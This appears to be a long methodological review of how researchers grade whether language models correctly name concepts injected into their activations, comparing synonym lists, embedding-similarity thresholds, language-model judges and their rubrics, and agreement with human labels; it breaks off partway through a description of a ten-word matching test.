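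Researchers can test the lists on pilot replies, remove words that fit another target equally well, and publish the lists before the main experiment. Feng and colleagues took similar precautions with their grader for factual questions. They froze it after development, then scored 998 new answers and sealed the scores before anyone labelled a sample of the answers by hand. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis code so that any later change could be detected. If a researcher finds a missing synonym after the main experiment, it is fairest to report the score both with and without it.

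### Comparison with human verdicts

The most direct recent evidence on matching rules comes from short answers to factual questions. Feng and colleagues compared several rules with human verdicts on two sets of answers. The first set came from a pilot in which they asked two models for concise answers, and people judged 115 correct and 26 incorrect. The second set came from a public collection of answers by five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Annotators looked up the facts themselves and judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. The percentages for this set are weighted to represent the full sample of 998.

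| Rule | Pilot: false rejects | Pilot: false accepts | Second set: false rejects | Second set: false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer must match | 48 of 115 (42%) | 0 of 26 | 82% | 1% |
| Answer must contain a reference | 19 of 115 (17%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 28% | 6% |

Both rules err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Matching the whole answer does much worse on the second set, probably because the systems in that set often replied in full sentences. Containment accepts many of the correct answers that whole-answer matching rejects, but it also accepts a few wrong ones.

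Some of the errors came from the reference lists. Feng and colleagues audited the lists for 52 of the pilot questions and found that 11 were partly wrong and another three were unresolved. For the second set, they estimate that people would judge about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the original collection to be factually correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct to be wrong. A match is therefore much more trustworthy than a failure to match.

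These figures may not carry over to injected concepts. Many factual questions have a name or date as the answer, and the reference list may already include several variants. An injection experiment usually has only one label, so false rejects could be more common for words with many synonyms, like "secrecy", and less common for words with few, like "milk". False accepts are probably more common in injection experiments, because injection steers the model toward the label, while a model answering a factual question isn't steered toward the reference answer.

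One compromise is to accept exact matches automatically and examine only the remaining answers more closely. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding details in crowded images, does this with a language model as the second grader. Human reviewers audited six runs of 300 questions each and disagreed with the automatic procedure on 64 replies, 61 of which it had wrongly accepted. The second grader was probably responsible for most of these errors, since the exact-match stage accepts only answers identical to the reference after minor clean-up. Adding a more flexible grader can thus replace false rejections with false acceptances.

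### Repeatable but not necessarily correct

A string-matching program always gives the same verdict on the same reply. Anyone with the replies and the code can reproduce the score, find the cause of each error, and rescore the replies with a different synonym list. This is the method's main advantage over human or language-model graders, whose verdicts may vary.

But a program can make the same mistake every time. When Feng and colleagues compared nine graders, exact matching of the whole answer gave identical results in both runs and still had the largest average error. They separate a grader's error into a part that is the same in every run and a part that fluctuates. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the fluctuating part, which string matching doesn't have, so averaging doesn't reduce its error. If it rejects "concealment" for "secrecy", running a thousand more trials makes the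 measured rate of correct answers more precise, but the rate is still too low.

Grading errors that all go in the same direction can also reverse a conclusion. In the pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact-match verdicts to choose between methods of estimating how likely an answer was to be correct. The chosen methods appeared better than the model's own stated confidence when exact matching was used to grade the answers, but worse when people graded them. The answers and confidence estimates were the same in both cases.

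String matching is also repeatable only with the same program. Two studies can both report "exact match" even if one searches for whole words and the other for strings of letters, or if only one counts "I notice" as a claim of detection. Researchers who use string matching should therefore publish their code and word lists with their scores.

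## Embedding similarity and the choice of threshold

A program that uses a synonym list can accept "hiddenness" for "secrecy" only if someone has put "hiddenness" on the list. With embedding similarity, the program instead computes a score for how close the answer is in meaning to the target word, and accepts the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

### From two words to a score

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and an encoder is a model that produces embeddings. As Durstewitz and Buehler explain, encoders rely on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Older encoders such as GloVe store one fixed vector for each word. Developers train newer encoders to compute a vector for a whole sentence and to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

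The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To get the top of the fraction, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. The bottom is the length of one vector times the length of the other. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three made-up ones show how it works:

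- secrecy = (3, 4, 0)
- concealment = (4, 3, 0)
- milk = (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5. The dot product of the vectors for "secrecy" and "concealment" is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, so their similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. The similarity between "secrecy" and "milk" is 12/25 = 0.48.

The grader accepts an answer if cos(answer, target) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. With t = 0.8, it accepts "concealment" and rejects "milk". A higher t makes the grader stricter.

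Researchers who run injection experiments do not appear to grade names by embedding similarity, so there is no encoder or threshold from the field to report. Lindsey used language-model judges, as did Lederman and Mahowald. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also used them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' measure of meaning ranks candidate concepts, which doesn't require a threshold.

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* (2026), Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman use cosine similarity only to measure how strongly a model's activations represent a concept. They trained Gemma-3-27B to name injected concepts, and it correctly named 84.6% of words absent from training. One of its misses was "perspicuity" for "perception", which they call a close semantic neighbour. Whether a similarity rule would accept that answer depends on the threshold t. "Perspicuity"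 means clarity, so a human grader might well reject it.

### Why opposites and siblings score high

Encoders learn from context, so they tend to place two words close together when people use them in similar sentences. Peace and war appear in the same histories, treaties and speeches, and cameras and phones appear in the same product reviews. Both pairs are therefore likely to score high, although it is wrong to answer with one word when the concept is the other.

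A threshold helps only if right names score higher than wrong ones. Suppose an encoder gives 0.60 to "secrecy" and "concealment", 0.65 to "cameras" and "phones", and 0.70 to "peace" and "war". Any threshold low enough to accept "concealment" for "secrecy" also accepts "phones" for "cameras" and "war" for "peace". A synonym list avoids this problem because its author decides on each word separately.

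Embedding similarity can stay high even when a sentence's meaning is reversed. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96 with the SONAR encoder. After the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity rose to 0.98. There is also some evidence on single words from models trained on images. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), a word was closer to its synonym than to its antonym in only 23 to 31 of 50 cases, depending on the model. Guessing would give 25. Encoders trained on text probably do better, but researchers should check this on their target words before relying on it.

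A low threshold can also give credit for default guesses. Lederman and Mahowald's targets include "banana", "cherry", "lemon", "fruit" and "puppy". A lenient similarity rule would probably accept Qwen3-235B's most common wrong name, "apple", for the first four, and its second most common, "dog", for "puppy".

### Unrelated words do not score zero

In the small example, "milk" scored 0.48 against "secrecy" because the second number is high in all three vectors. Suppose the second number averages 3 across the vocabulary and the other two average 0. Subtracting these averages leaves (3, 1, 0) for "secrecy", (4, 0, 0) for "concealment" and (0, 0, 4) for "milk". The similarity of "secrecy" to "concealment" is then 0.95, almost unchanged, while its similarity to "milk" falls to 0.

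Vectors taken from inside a language model can have the same problem. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes concept vectors made by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept. Concepts of the same genre shared those texts, and their vectors had a median similarity of 0.73. The 500 concept vectors from Gemma-3-27B described earlier had an average similarity of 0.03, so a score of 0.7 would be unusual among them but ordinary in the first set.

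A high baseline similarity can make weak answers look good. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026), vision-language models named concepts that images suggested indirectly. Most of their answers had a similarity of between 0.75 and 0.9 to the correct word under the BERT encoder, so a threshold of 0.75 would have accepted most of them. But the same models performed well below people on the study's dataset, and the researchers warn that the high similarities do not show human-level understanding.

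To find the baseline, a researcher can compare each answer with target words from other trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scored answers against unrelated labels and found that this did not produce correct identifications. With embeddings, the same pairing would show how high a wrong name typically scores. The researcher can then restate each similarity s as a distance from the baseline:

z = (s − mean of mismatched pairs) / standard deviation of mismatched pairs

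A similarity of 0.80 is two standard deviations above the baseline if mismatched pairs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but seven above it if they average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* reports similarities in a comparable way, relative to the average over all pairs of words in its vocabulary. Measuring against a baseline makes encoders easier to compare, but it doesn't separate synonyms from opposites, since both can be far above the baseline.

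### Comparing a word with a whole reply

The scores also depend on how much text the encoder receives. The embedding of a full reply represents the model's claim to have detected a concept, its hedging and its remarks about the conversation, as well as the concept it names. A reply that names "concealment" will usually score lower against "secrecy" than the word "concealment" alone, and its score will vary with its length and style. A threshold set on pairs of words therefore can't be used for full replies.

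Comparing the reply with a full sentence, such as "I detect an injected thought about secrecy", creates a different problem, because a reply about milk might share every word except the last. The grant-funding example suggests that this pair would still score high, despite naming different concepts. It also suggests that similarity is a poor way to tell a claim of detection from a denial, so the "ocean" reply needs a separate check for detection.

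The simplest solution is to extract the name first and compare word with word. Some prompts already ask for the name in a separate field. Free-form replies may contain several names, so the experimenter needs a rule for scoring them. Taking the highest score works for a reply such as "concealment, hiddenness or privacy", but it gives the model more chances to pass. If a wrong name has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold t, a reply with three independent wrong names has a 14% chance of passing.

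### Setting the threshold

No value of t is right for every encoder and list of targets. A researcher can choose one as follows:

1. Collect names from pilot trials with the same models and target words as the main experiment.
2. Have people mark each name right or wrong without seeing its similarity score.
3. For every possible t, calculate the share of right names accepted and the share of wrong names accepted, and plot one against the other.
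4. Choose t and fix it before the main experiment.
5. Report the main result at that t and over a range of values around it.

The plot in step 3 is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If right names score no higher than wrong ones, the curve follows the diagonal, and the researcher should choose another grading method. The table shows part of such a comparison for a made-up sample of 100 names, where people judged 40 right and 60 wrong.

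| t | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Total errors | Measured identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 18 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 30 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 13 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 35 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 14 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 38 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 22 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 60 | 38 | 78% |

The true rate is 40%, but the measured rate ranges from 22% to 78% depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 produces the fewest errors, but 0.7 gives a measured rate closer to the true one because its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel out.

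That cancellation depends on how many of the names are right. Suppose a weaker model names only 10 concepts in 100 correctly, and the grader accepts right and wrong names at the same rates as before at each threshold. At t = 0.7, the grader would accept about nine right names and 13 or 14 wrong ones, for a measured rate of about 22%, more than double the true rate. At t = 0.8, the measured rate would be 12%. Many models in injection experiments name few concepts correctly, so keeping false accepts rare is especially important.

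*Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) calibrates a threshold this way to judge whether a model has extracted the right hypothesis from a scientific paper. The researchers labelled a set of examples by hand, computed similarities with a Gemini encoder and chose t = 0.89 because it gave the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that are accepted).

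Even at the best threshold, F1 was only 0.72. If precision and recall were both 0.72, 28% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and the rule would reject 28% of the right ones. One wrong extraction made a different prediction about a different subject from the correct hypothesis, but it scored 0.875, just below the threshold, largely because both contained the phrase "covert influence".

### Results from other open-answer tasks

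The largest comparison of embedding scores with another grader is in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026). In a test called NameRank, Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other named things. A language-model judge decided whether each reply contained a specific, correct fact that the question had not supplied. Li and Shi also recorded the embedding similarity between each reply and a reference answer.

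The mean similarity was 0.88 for the 84,518 replies that the judge counted as recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that it did not, excluding refusals. A gap of 0.08 is useful only if the scores within each group vary little. If both groups followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.84 would misclassify about 2% of each group. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it would misclassify about 25%. Li and Shi report that the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to replace the judge.

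Li and Shi attribute the overlap to the fact that embeddings measure topic. An invented biography of a computer scientist is still about computer science, so it resembles the real one. The comparison relies on the judge's verdicts instead of human labels, and some of those verdicts are probably wrong. However, when Li and Shi had two other language models grade a sample of the replies, the two agreed with the original judge on 94% and 84% of the sample. Mistakes by the judge are therefore unlikely to account for most of the overlap. Replies in NameRank run to about 150 words, so single names may be easier to separate. But answering "phones" when the concept is "cameras" is the same kind of error, because the answer is wrong but on the right topic.

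*CogniFold* (2026) shows how a score changes with the threshold. CogniFold is a memory system for AI agents that groups a stream of events into concepts. To test it, the researchers compared its concepts with a prepared list, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small encoder and a threshold of 0.75. They combined the F1 score from this matching with a language model's rating of concept quality and called the result "Harmony".

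| Threshold | Harmony | Estimated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.501 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 0.489 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.476 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.452 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.418 | 0.29 |

Harmony fell by 17% from the lowest threshold to the highest. The matching score must have fallen further, because the quality rating doesn't depend on the threshold. The F1 estimates in the last column, which hold that rating at its reported average of 0.733, fall by nearly a quarter.

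The researchers say the seven systems they compared ranked in the same order at every threshold, but they give scores at each threshold only for CogniFold. CogniFold led by a wide margin at 0.75, where the next best system scored 0.323. Changing the threshold is more likely to change a ranking when the scores are close, as with the naming rates of 13.9% for Qwen3-235B and 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B.

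Both results come from other tasks, so we can't use them to determine which threshold would suit injected concepts or how many errors it would cause. Finding out would require hand-labelled names from injection trials.

### Which model should supply the embeddings

A researcher could use the tested model as the encoder by building a concept vector for the answer and comparing it with the injected one. This has some appeal because the injected concept is a vector in that model. If the model's vectors for "secrecy" and "concealment" were nearly identical, "concealment" would be a good description of an injected "secrecy" vector.

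A grader that uses the tested model's own vectors may accept answers that reflect the model's confusions. If a model represents cameras and phones in almost the same way, it may answer "phones" after a "cameras" injection, and its vectors for the two concepts will be similar enough for the grader to accept the answer. A model that barely distinguishes between concepts would therefore get the most lenient grading. Comparisons between models would also be unfair, because each would have a different grader.

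The tested model's vectors are more suitable for designing trials. *Introspection or entropy*, a 2026 forum post, tested 14 open-weight models by asking about one concept while injecting another. It paired each of 50 concepts with the five whose vectors were furthest from it in the tested model. These pairs should be the easiest for the model to tell apart, yet no model leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question. Similarity was used only to select the pairs, so it couldn't cause a wrong answer to be marked correct.

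For grading, an encoder from a different developer is safer but only partly independent. Most encoders are trained on similar text, so they may all place opposites close together. Using more than one helps reveal errors specific to a single encoder. Durstewitz and Buehler repeated their analysis of personal definitions with three encoders of different designs and sizes, and the results held. In an injection experiment, each encoder would need its own threshold, set on the same hand-labelled names. The researcher could then read the answers to which the encoders give different grades.

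## Language models as judges of the answer

Synonym lists and similarity thresholds apply a fixed rule to an answer that the model can phrase in any way. Most researchers who run injection experiments instead have a second language model, called the judge, read the reply and decide whether it names the injected concept. They write the judge's criteria into a set of instructions called a rubric.

A language model judge can accept "concealment" for "secrecy" without a list of synonyms, and it can follow a reply that hedges or changes direction. It is also fast. Lederman and Mahowald collected 61,575 replies from Qwen3-235B and 26,272 from Llama 3.1 405B in their first experiment. A person who spent 20 seconds on each reply would need almost 490 hours to grade them.

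### What the judge receives and returns

Lindsey's set-up is typical. He wrote a template with gaps for the question, the model's reply and the target word. For each trial, a program fills the gaps and sends the text to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The template also contains the grading criteria and sample replies with the correct verdicts. The judge may reason in writing first, but it must end with YES or NO.

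Lindsey split the grading into several prompts. In one, the judge decides whether the reply is coherent. In another, it decides whether the model claims to have noticed an injected thought and then identifies it correctly. A trial counts as a success only if the judge answers YES to both.

Lederman and Mahowald do all the grading with one prompt to Claude 3 Haiku, which returns six labels. These record whether the response is coherent, whether it claims a detection, whether the target word appears, which concept the tested model identifies, whether the claim comes before the word, and whether the tested model shows awareness that the concept is in its thoughts.

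Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give the judge much less to read, only the target and the single word the tested model wrote in the "thought" field. The judge returns SAME, RELATED or UNRELATED. This leaves less room for misreading, but it works only if the tested model answers in one word.

### Three rubrics for the name

Lindsey's rubric contains three slightly inconsistent tests for the name. Under the first, the judge should answer YES if the model identifies the thought as "related to" the target word. The next sentence is narrower and requires a thought about the word or "a closely related concept". Under a later line, the judge should answer NO if the name is "unrelated" to the word.

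Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, gave almost the same text to a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their copy even keeps a duplicate sample reply that is apparently a mistake in Lindsey's list.

For forced identification, where the researchers write the claim of detection themselves, Macar and colleagues used a looser judge prompt. The judge must accept any coherent reply that mentions the word or a closely related concept. It should reject a reply that lists several unrelated concepts without the target, which suggests that a list of guesses passes if it includes the target. In one experiment on 100 concepts, Gemma-3-27B had a forced identification rate of 57.7% under this prompt. This rate and the introspection rate come from different rubrics as well as different tasks, which complicates comparing them.

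Lederman and Mahowald tell their judge to be "VERY lenient" and to accept broader and narrower terms, associated concepts and anything in the same semantic neighbourhood. Their examples include "weather" for "lightning", "cold" for "snow" and "animal" for "deer". The judge should mark a name wrong only if it has no semantic connection to the target, such as "apple" for "algorithms". These criteria appear only in the appendix, while the main text describes a correct identification simply as one that names the injected concept.

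| | Lindsey | Macar and colleagues, forced identification | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Names to accept | "related to" the word, or a "closely related concept" | the word or a "closely related concept" | the word, broader and narrower terms, associates, the same semantic neighbourhood |
| Names to reject | unrelated | different and unrelated | no semantic connection |
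| No clear name | no separate rule | reject | separate label |
| Claim of detection | required | researchers supply it | separate label |
| Order of claim and name | claim first, or together | no rule | separate label |
| Coherence | separate prompt | required | separate label |

The sample replies in the judge's prompt matter as much as the rules. All three of Lindsey's examples of replies to accept contain the target word, and the only wrong name among his examples to reject is an unrelated concept, so the judge has no example of how to grade a near miss. Lederman and Mahowald include near misses, but only ones the judge should accept.

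Lederman and Mahowald used a second rubric in a later experiment. There, the judge reads the reply a few words at a time to find where the model settles on a concept. The rubric accepts synonyms, subtypes and concepts in the same category, so "apple" would count as correct when the concept is "banana". "Apple" is also the default guess that the experiment was tracking.

### The eight test answers under the rubrics

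The next table applies each rubric's wording to the eight test answers. "Open" means the wording allows either verdict. Lindsey's column also covers the main prompt that Macar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini. For forced identification, only the name matters.

| Target | Answer | Lindsey | Forced identification | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | concealment, hiddenness or privacy | accept | accept | accept the name |
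| all caps | loudness or shouting | open | open | accept |
| poetry | language itself, or perhaps poetry | accept | accept | accept |
| ocean | denies an injection, then mentions a calm ocean | reject | does not arise | reject |
| lightning | weather | open | open | accept |
| cameras | phones | open | open | accept |
| peace | war | open | open | accept |
| trees | apple | open | open | accept |

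Lindsey's wording settles three of the eight answers but leaves the other five unclear. For example, "weather" is related to lightning, so it passes under one sentence of the rubric. It might fail under the next, because it may not be "closely" related and a broader term could count as "some other concept". The line about unrelated names doesn't apply. Lindsey gives no rule for names between closely related and unrelated, so each judge has to supply one, and two judges who both follow the text could report different identification rates.

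Lederman and Mahowald leave much less to the judge's discretion. Their rubric accepts every name in the table, including "war" for "peace" and the default guess "apple" for "trees". This makes the verdicts more predictable, but it also credits answers that don't identify the target or that describe it falsely.

In the "secrecy" answer, Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed something that "might be" an injected thought. One of Lindsey's acceptable sample replies is similarly tentative, so the hedge does not count against the answer under Lindsey's criteria. Lederman and Mahowald's prompt, however, has a separate label for uncertain claims, with "I might be detecting something" as one example. They count a name as correct only if the reply explicitly claims a detection, so their rubric could exclude this answer even though it is the most generous about names.

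The three labels that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues use mostly solve this problem. Their judge can label "weather", "phones", "war" and "apple" RELATED, and the researchers can then decide whether to count related answers, and later change their minds, without running the judge again.

### Several conditions in one verdict

A YES under Lindsey's main prompt means that the model claimed a detection and then named the concept. A NO doesn't show whether the claim, the name or the order was wrong. If a new version of a model scores lower, it may be naming concepts less accurately or just mentioning them before it claims a detection.

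The ordering condition exists because a model can read its own output. Once it has written about the injected concept, it can work out what the researcher injected without any access to its internal state. Lindsey therefore rejects a reply if the model claims a detection only after using the target word "or a closely related word". The notion of a related word thus appears in both the naming condition and the ordering condition, with opposite effects. These constructed replies to a "lightning" injection show how:

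| Reply | Only "lightning" counts | "Storm" counts as well |
|---|---|---|
| I detect an injected thought about a storm. | reject, because the name is wrong | accept |
| A storm is gathering. I detect an injected thought about lightning. | accept | reject, because a related word came first |

A judge that counts more words as related to the concept accepts more names, but it also disqualifies more replies for mentioning the concept too early. A more lenient judge can therefore lower the score as well as raise it, unlike a longer synonym list.

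Whether a reply claims detection before it hints at the concept can depend on how the judge reads it. After a "garlic" injection, Gemma-3-27B first wrote that it detected a "pungent little fellow", then claimed there was an injected thought, and then named garlic. The reply passes if the judge counts "I detect" as the claim, but it may fail if the judge waits for the words "injected thought" and treats "pungent" as closely related to garlic.

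Counting related words as mentions of the concept makes sense for the ordering condition, since a model that has written about storms could easily guess lightning. It makes less sense for naming, where "storm" may fit several targets, so the two conditions probably need separate definitions. Lederman and Mahowald come closer to this by recording order under its own label. In one of their sample gradings, the model writes "algorithms" before identifying it as the injected thought. The judge should still mark the identification correct, although the reply would fail under Lindsey's rubric.

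Studies score incoherent replies differently. Lindsey counts them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald remove them before calculating their rates, so the judge's coherence verdicts also determine the number of trials in the denominator. If 100 trials produce ten correct names and 20 garbled replies, the success rate is 10% by Lindsey's method and 12.5% by theirs. The difference can be much larger at high injection strengths. Lederman and Mahowald keep a strength in their results if at least 5% of the replies are coherent at every layer, so they could exclude up to 95% of the replies at some settings.

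Macar and colleagues require coherent replies in their judge prompts for detection and forced identification, but not in the prompt that combines detection with naming. Strong injections can make a model repeat the target word, so this omission could matter for replies that claim detection and then collapse into repetition.

### Where judges make mistakes

Lindsey's main prompt contains the target word about 20 times, which may bias the judge. Suppose a model reports a sense of something dark, quiet and hidden. A judge checking for "caverns" may see a match, and so may one checking for "secrecy", though neither would have guessed its target from the reply alone. Lederman and Mahowald provide a "vague" label for replies that don't clearly identify a concept. A judge that can answer only YES or NO has to grade a vague reply as if it named a right or wrong concept.

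Li and Shi designed their NameRank judge to resist this kind of leniency. It can use its background knowledge to reject a claim, but it may credit a fact only after verifying it. They tested the rule by asking models about people and things that don't exist. Recognition rates were at most 2% for fictional people and artifacts, but 6% for fictional papers, because their descriptive titles allowed plausible guesses. The result suggests that a strict rubric can keep false accepts rare and that they are more likely when the target is guessable, although verifying a fact is easier than deciding how close two concepts are.

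Small judges also tend to accept too many answers. Lederman and Mahowald call their grader "sometimes overly permissive", and in one experiment they counted appearances of the target word instead, because they considered string matching more exact. Their grader was Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, but they had also told it to be very lenient, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the instructions. Size may matter less when the question is narrow. One of the judges that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used, gpt-oss-20b, has only about 20 billion parameters, but it compared single words almost as a person would.

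A judge's verdict can change with the wording of the rubric or from one run to the next. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it may reach a different verdict on the same reply, especially if it reasons in writing first. Macar and colleagues cite judge noise as one reason detection rates vary for the same concept. Li and Shi ran their judge at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. This removes most of the noise but not the judge's consistent errors.

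A judge may also favour models from its own family. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade nine Claude models, including itself. He cites earlier research finding that language models recognise and favour their own writing. This preference may not carry over to checking a name against a known target, which leaves less room for taste. Related models may also share associations. If Claude models tend to connect secrecy with privacy, a Claude judge may find "privacy" a more natural answer for "secrecy" than another judge would. Favouritism towards Claude in general can't explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other Claude models, but it could raise all their scores.

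Other researchers used judges from outside the tested models' families. Lederman and Mahowald had a Claude model grade Qwen and Llama, and Macar and colleagues had an OpenAI model grade Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used two judges. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was also among the models they tested, so they chose the second from an unrelated family.

### How often judges agree with people

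The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. If only 20% of the names are right, a judge that rejects everything agrees with a perfect human grader 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that rejects everything gets 0.

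Only Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues provide direct evidence on grading the names of injected concepts. One person labelled 307 pairs of target and answer from all six of their models without seeing the automatic verdicts. Agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, was 0.93 and 0.95 for the two language-model judges, 0.92 for exact matching, and only 0.65 for the rule that finds the nearest of the 150 concepts by embedding.

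The judges did very well, but so did exact matching, a plain search for the target word. Exact matching and the judge gpt-oss-20b also gave the same success rate for five of the six models. For the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, exact matching gave 47 successes in 150 trials, gpt-oss-20b gave 48, and the embedding rule gave 52.

This agreement probably reflects an easy task. The targets were all things that can appear in a picture, such as "dog" and "airplane", and most have few synonyms. The models answered in one word, and the judge applied nearly the same definition as the person. The audit does not show how well Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether a paragraph about hiddenness names "secrecy". It also measures only whether the judge applies the definition as a person would, not whether the definition is good.

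Text steered towards a concept is a somewhat closer comparison for long replies. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers scored 1,200 continuations from 0 to 2 using the same instructions as the judge, without knowing which model or method had produced each one. They found their agreement with the judge sufficient on whether the text contained the intended concept, but less satisfactory on whether it followed the instruction. In 176 cases, a person rated the text as weakly related to the instruction and the judge rated it as strongly related. A judge with the same tendency when grading concept names would mark near misses as correct.

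Language models that judge short factual answers often agree with people about 90% of the time. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2 as correct or incorrect, using the question and a reference answer. The judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the final human label on 278 answers (92.7%). It agreed with a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, at almost the same rate, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with people because two models can make the same mistake.

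Some judges are stricter than human raters, and others are more lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, reports 88.3% agreement between its judge and human raters on answers from GPT-4o. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.74. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct but accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect. Many of the answers it wrongly rejected were true but underspecified, as "weather" is for "lightning". The judge of steered text was often more lenient than people about whether the text followed the instruction. Neither the size nor the direction of a judge's error on one task can therefore be assumed to hold on another.

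Judges also make mistakes about whether a model has answered. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator disagreed about whether a model had declined to answer in 16 of 100 replies. In ten of those, only the judge labeled the reply a refusal. A judge that made a similar mistake in an injection experiment would score a hesitant claim of detection as a denial.

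The same study's rubric for factual answers uses examples to settle difficult cases in advance. One example question has two correct names, Malia and Sasha. The judge should accept a hedged answer that gives both, but reject an answer that omits a name or adds a wrong one. None of the three injection rubrics includes an example of a reply that names the target alongside a different concept, such as "language itself, or perhaps poetry".

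A model judge can disagree with people even when those people agree with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two locally run judges with nine annotators on 300 responses. The annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so differences among people could explain very little of a judge's error. People are likely to disagree more about near misses in injection experiments. If two people disagree about whether "shouting" names "all caps", the rubric needs fixing before anyone attributes errors to the judge.

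### Which introspection studies checked their judges

Few studies of injected concepts report whether people agree with the judge's grading of the concepts a model names. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) used GPT-5-nano to grade Llama 3.1 8B's answers under criteria adapted from Lindsey's, but did not report whether people agreed with its grades.

| Study | Judge | Reported check of names against human labels |
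|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Sonnet 4 | none for the injected-thoughts experiment |
| Macar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | none in the main text |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Claude 3 Haiku | none |
| Hahami and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | none in the main text |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b | 307 answers, one annotator |

Macar and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their reliance on a judge "may introduce systematic biases that propagate through our analyses". Running 100 trials for most concepts, as they did, can't average out a systematic error.

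Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B detected and named the concept on 20% of trials at its best setting, and stress that this exactly matches Lindsey's figure for far more capable models. The match is weak evidence that the models are equally good at the task, because different judges graded them. The samples also appear to be small. Other best rates in the same table are 18.2% and 55.6%, which fit two successes in 11 trials and five in nine. With about ten trials per setting, one mistaken verdict would move the rate by about ten percentage points. The researchers didn't need a judge in later experiments, because they compared the scores that the model assigned to fixed answers, such as "YES" and "NO" or sentence numbers.

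A check of the judge doesn't have to cover every reply. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges using 1,994 answers, each annotated by three experts, but a few hundred answers would be enough to find a large bias in a single judge. A random sample would be inefficient, because most of it would be denials, exact matches and obviously wrong names such as "apple" for "algorithms". Researchers should oversample replies that the judge accepted even though they don't contain the target word, since these will include most of the disputed names. They should also include some rejected names, to find false rejects, and then weight the results to represent all the replies.

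Lederman and Mahowald's judge records separately whether each reply contains the target word and whether the identification is correct. These labels are already enough to count the replies marked correct that don't contain the word, which would show how much of the 13.9% for Qwen3-235B depends on the lenient rule. Two people could then read a sample of those replies.

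## Matching the answer to a list of candidates

Lindsey's rubric does not settle whether "weather" is close enough to "lightning", and Lederman and Mahowald's accepts almost any related word. A researcher can avoid deciding how close is close enough by comparing the answer with several candidate concepts, one of which is the target and the rest decoys. The answer is correct if it fits the target best.

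Researchers match answers to a list of candidates in two ways. In some experiments, the tested model names the concept freely, and a grader matches that name to the list without knowing the target. In others, the model sees the list and picks from it, so it doesn't have to come up with a name.

### Lindsey's ten-word test

Lindsey combined free naming with a list when he tested whether models can tell an injected thought from the text they are reading. He injected an unrelated concept, such as "bread", on the tokens of an ordinary sentence. In one prompt, he asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence. In another, he asked it to repeat the sentence, which it should get wrong if it mistakes the injected concept for text.

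The grading of the named word has four steps:

1. A program takes the model's reply, which is at most five tokens long.
2. It makes a list of ten words: the target and nine decoys drawn at random from the other 49 target words.
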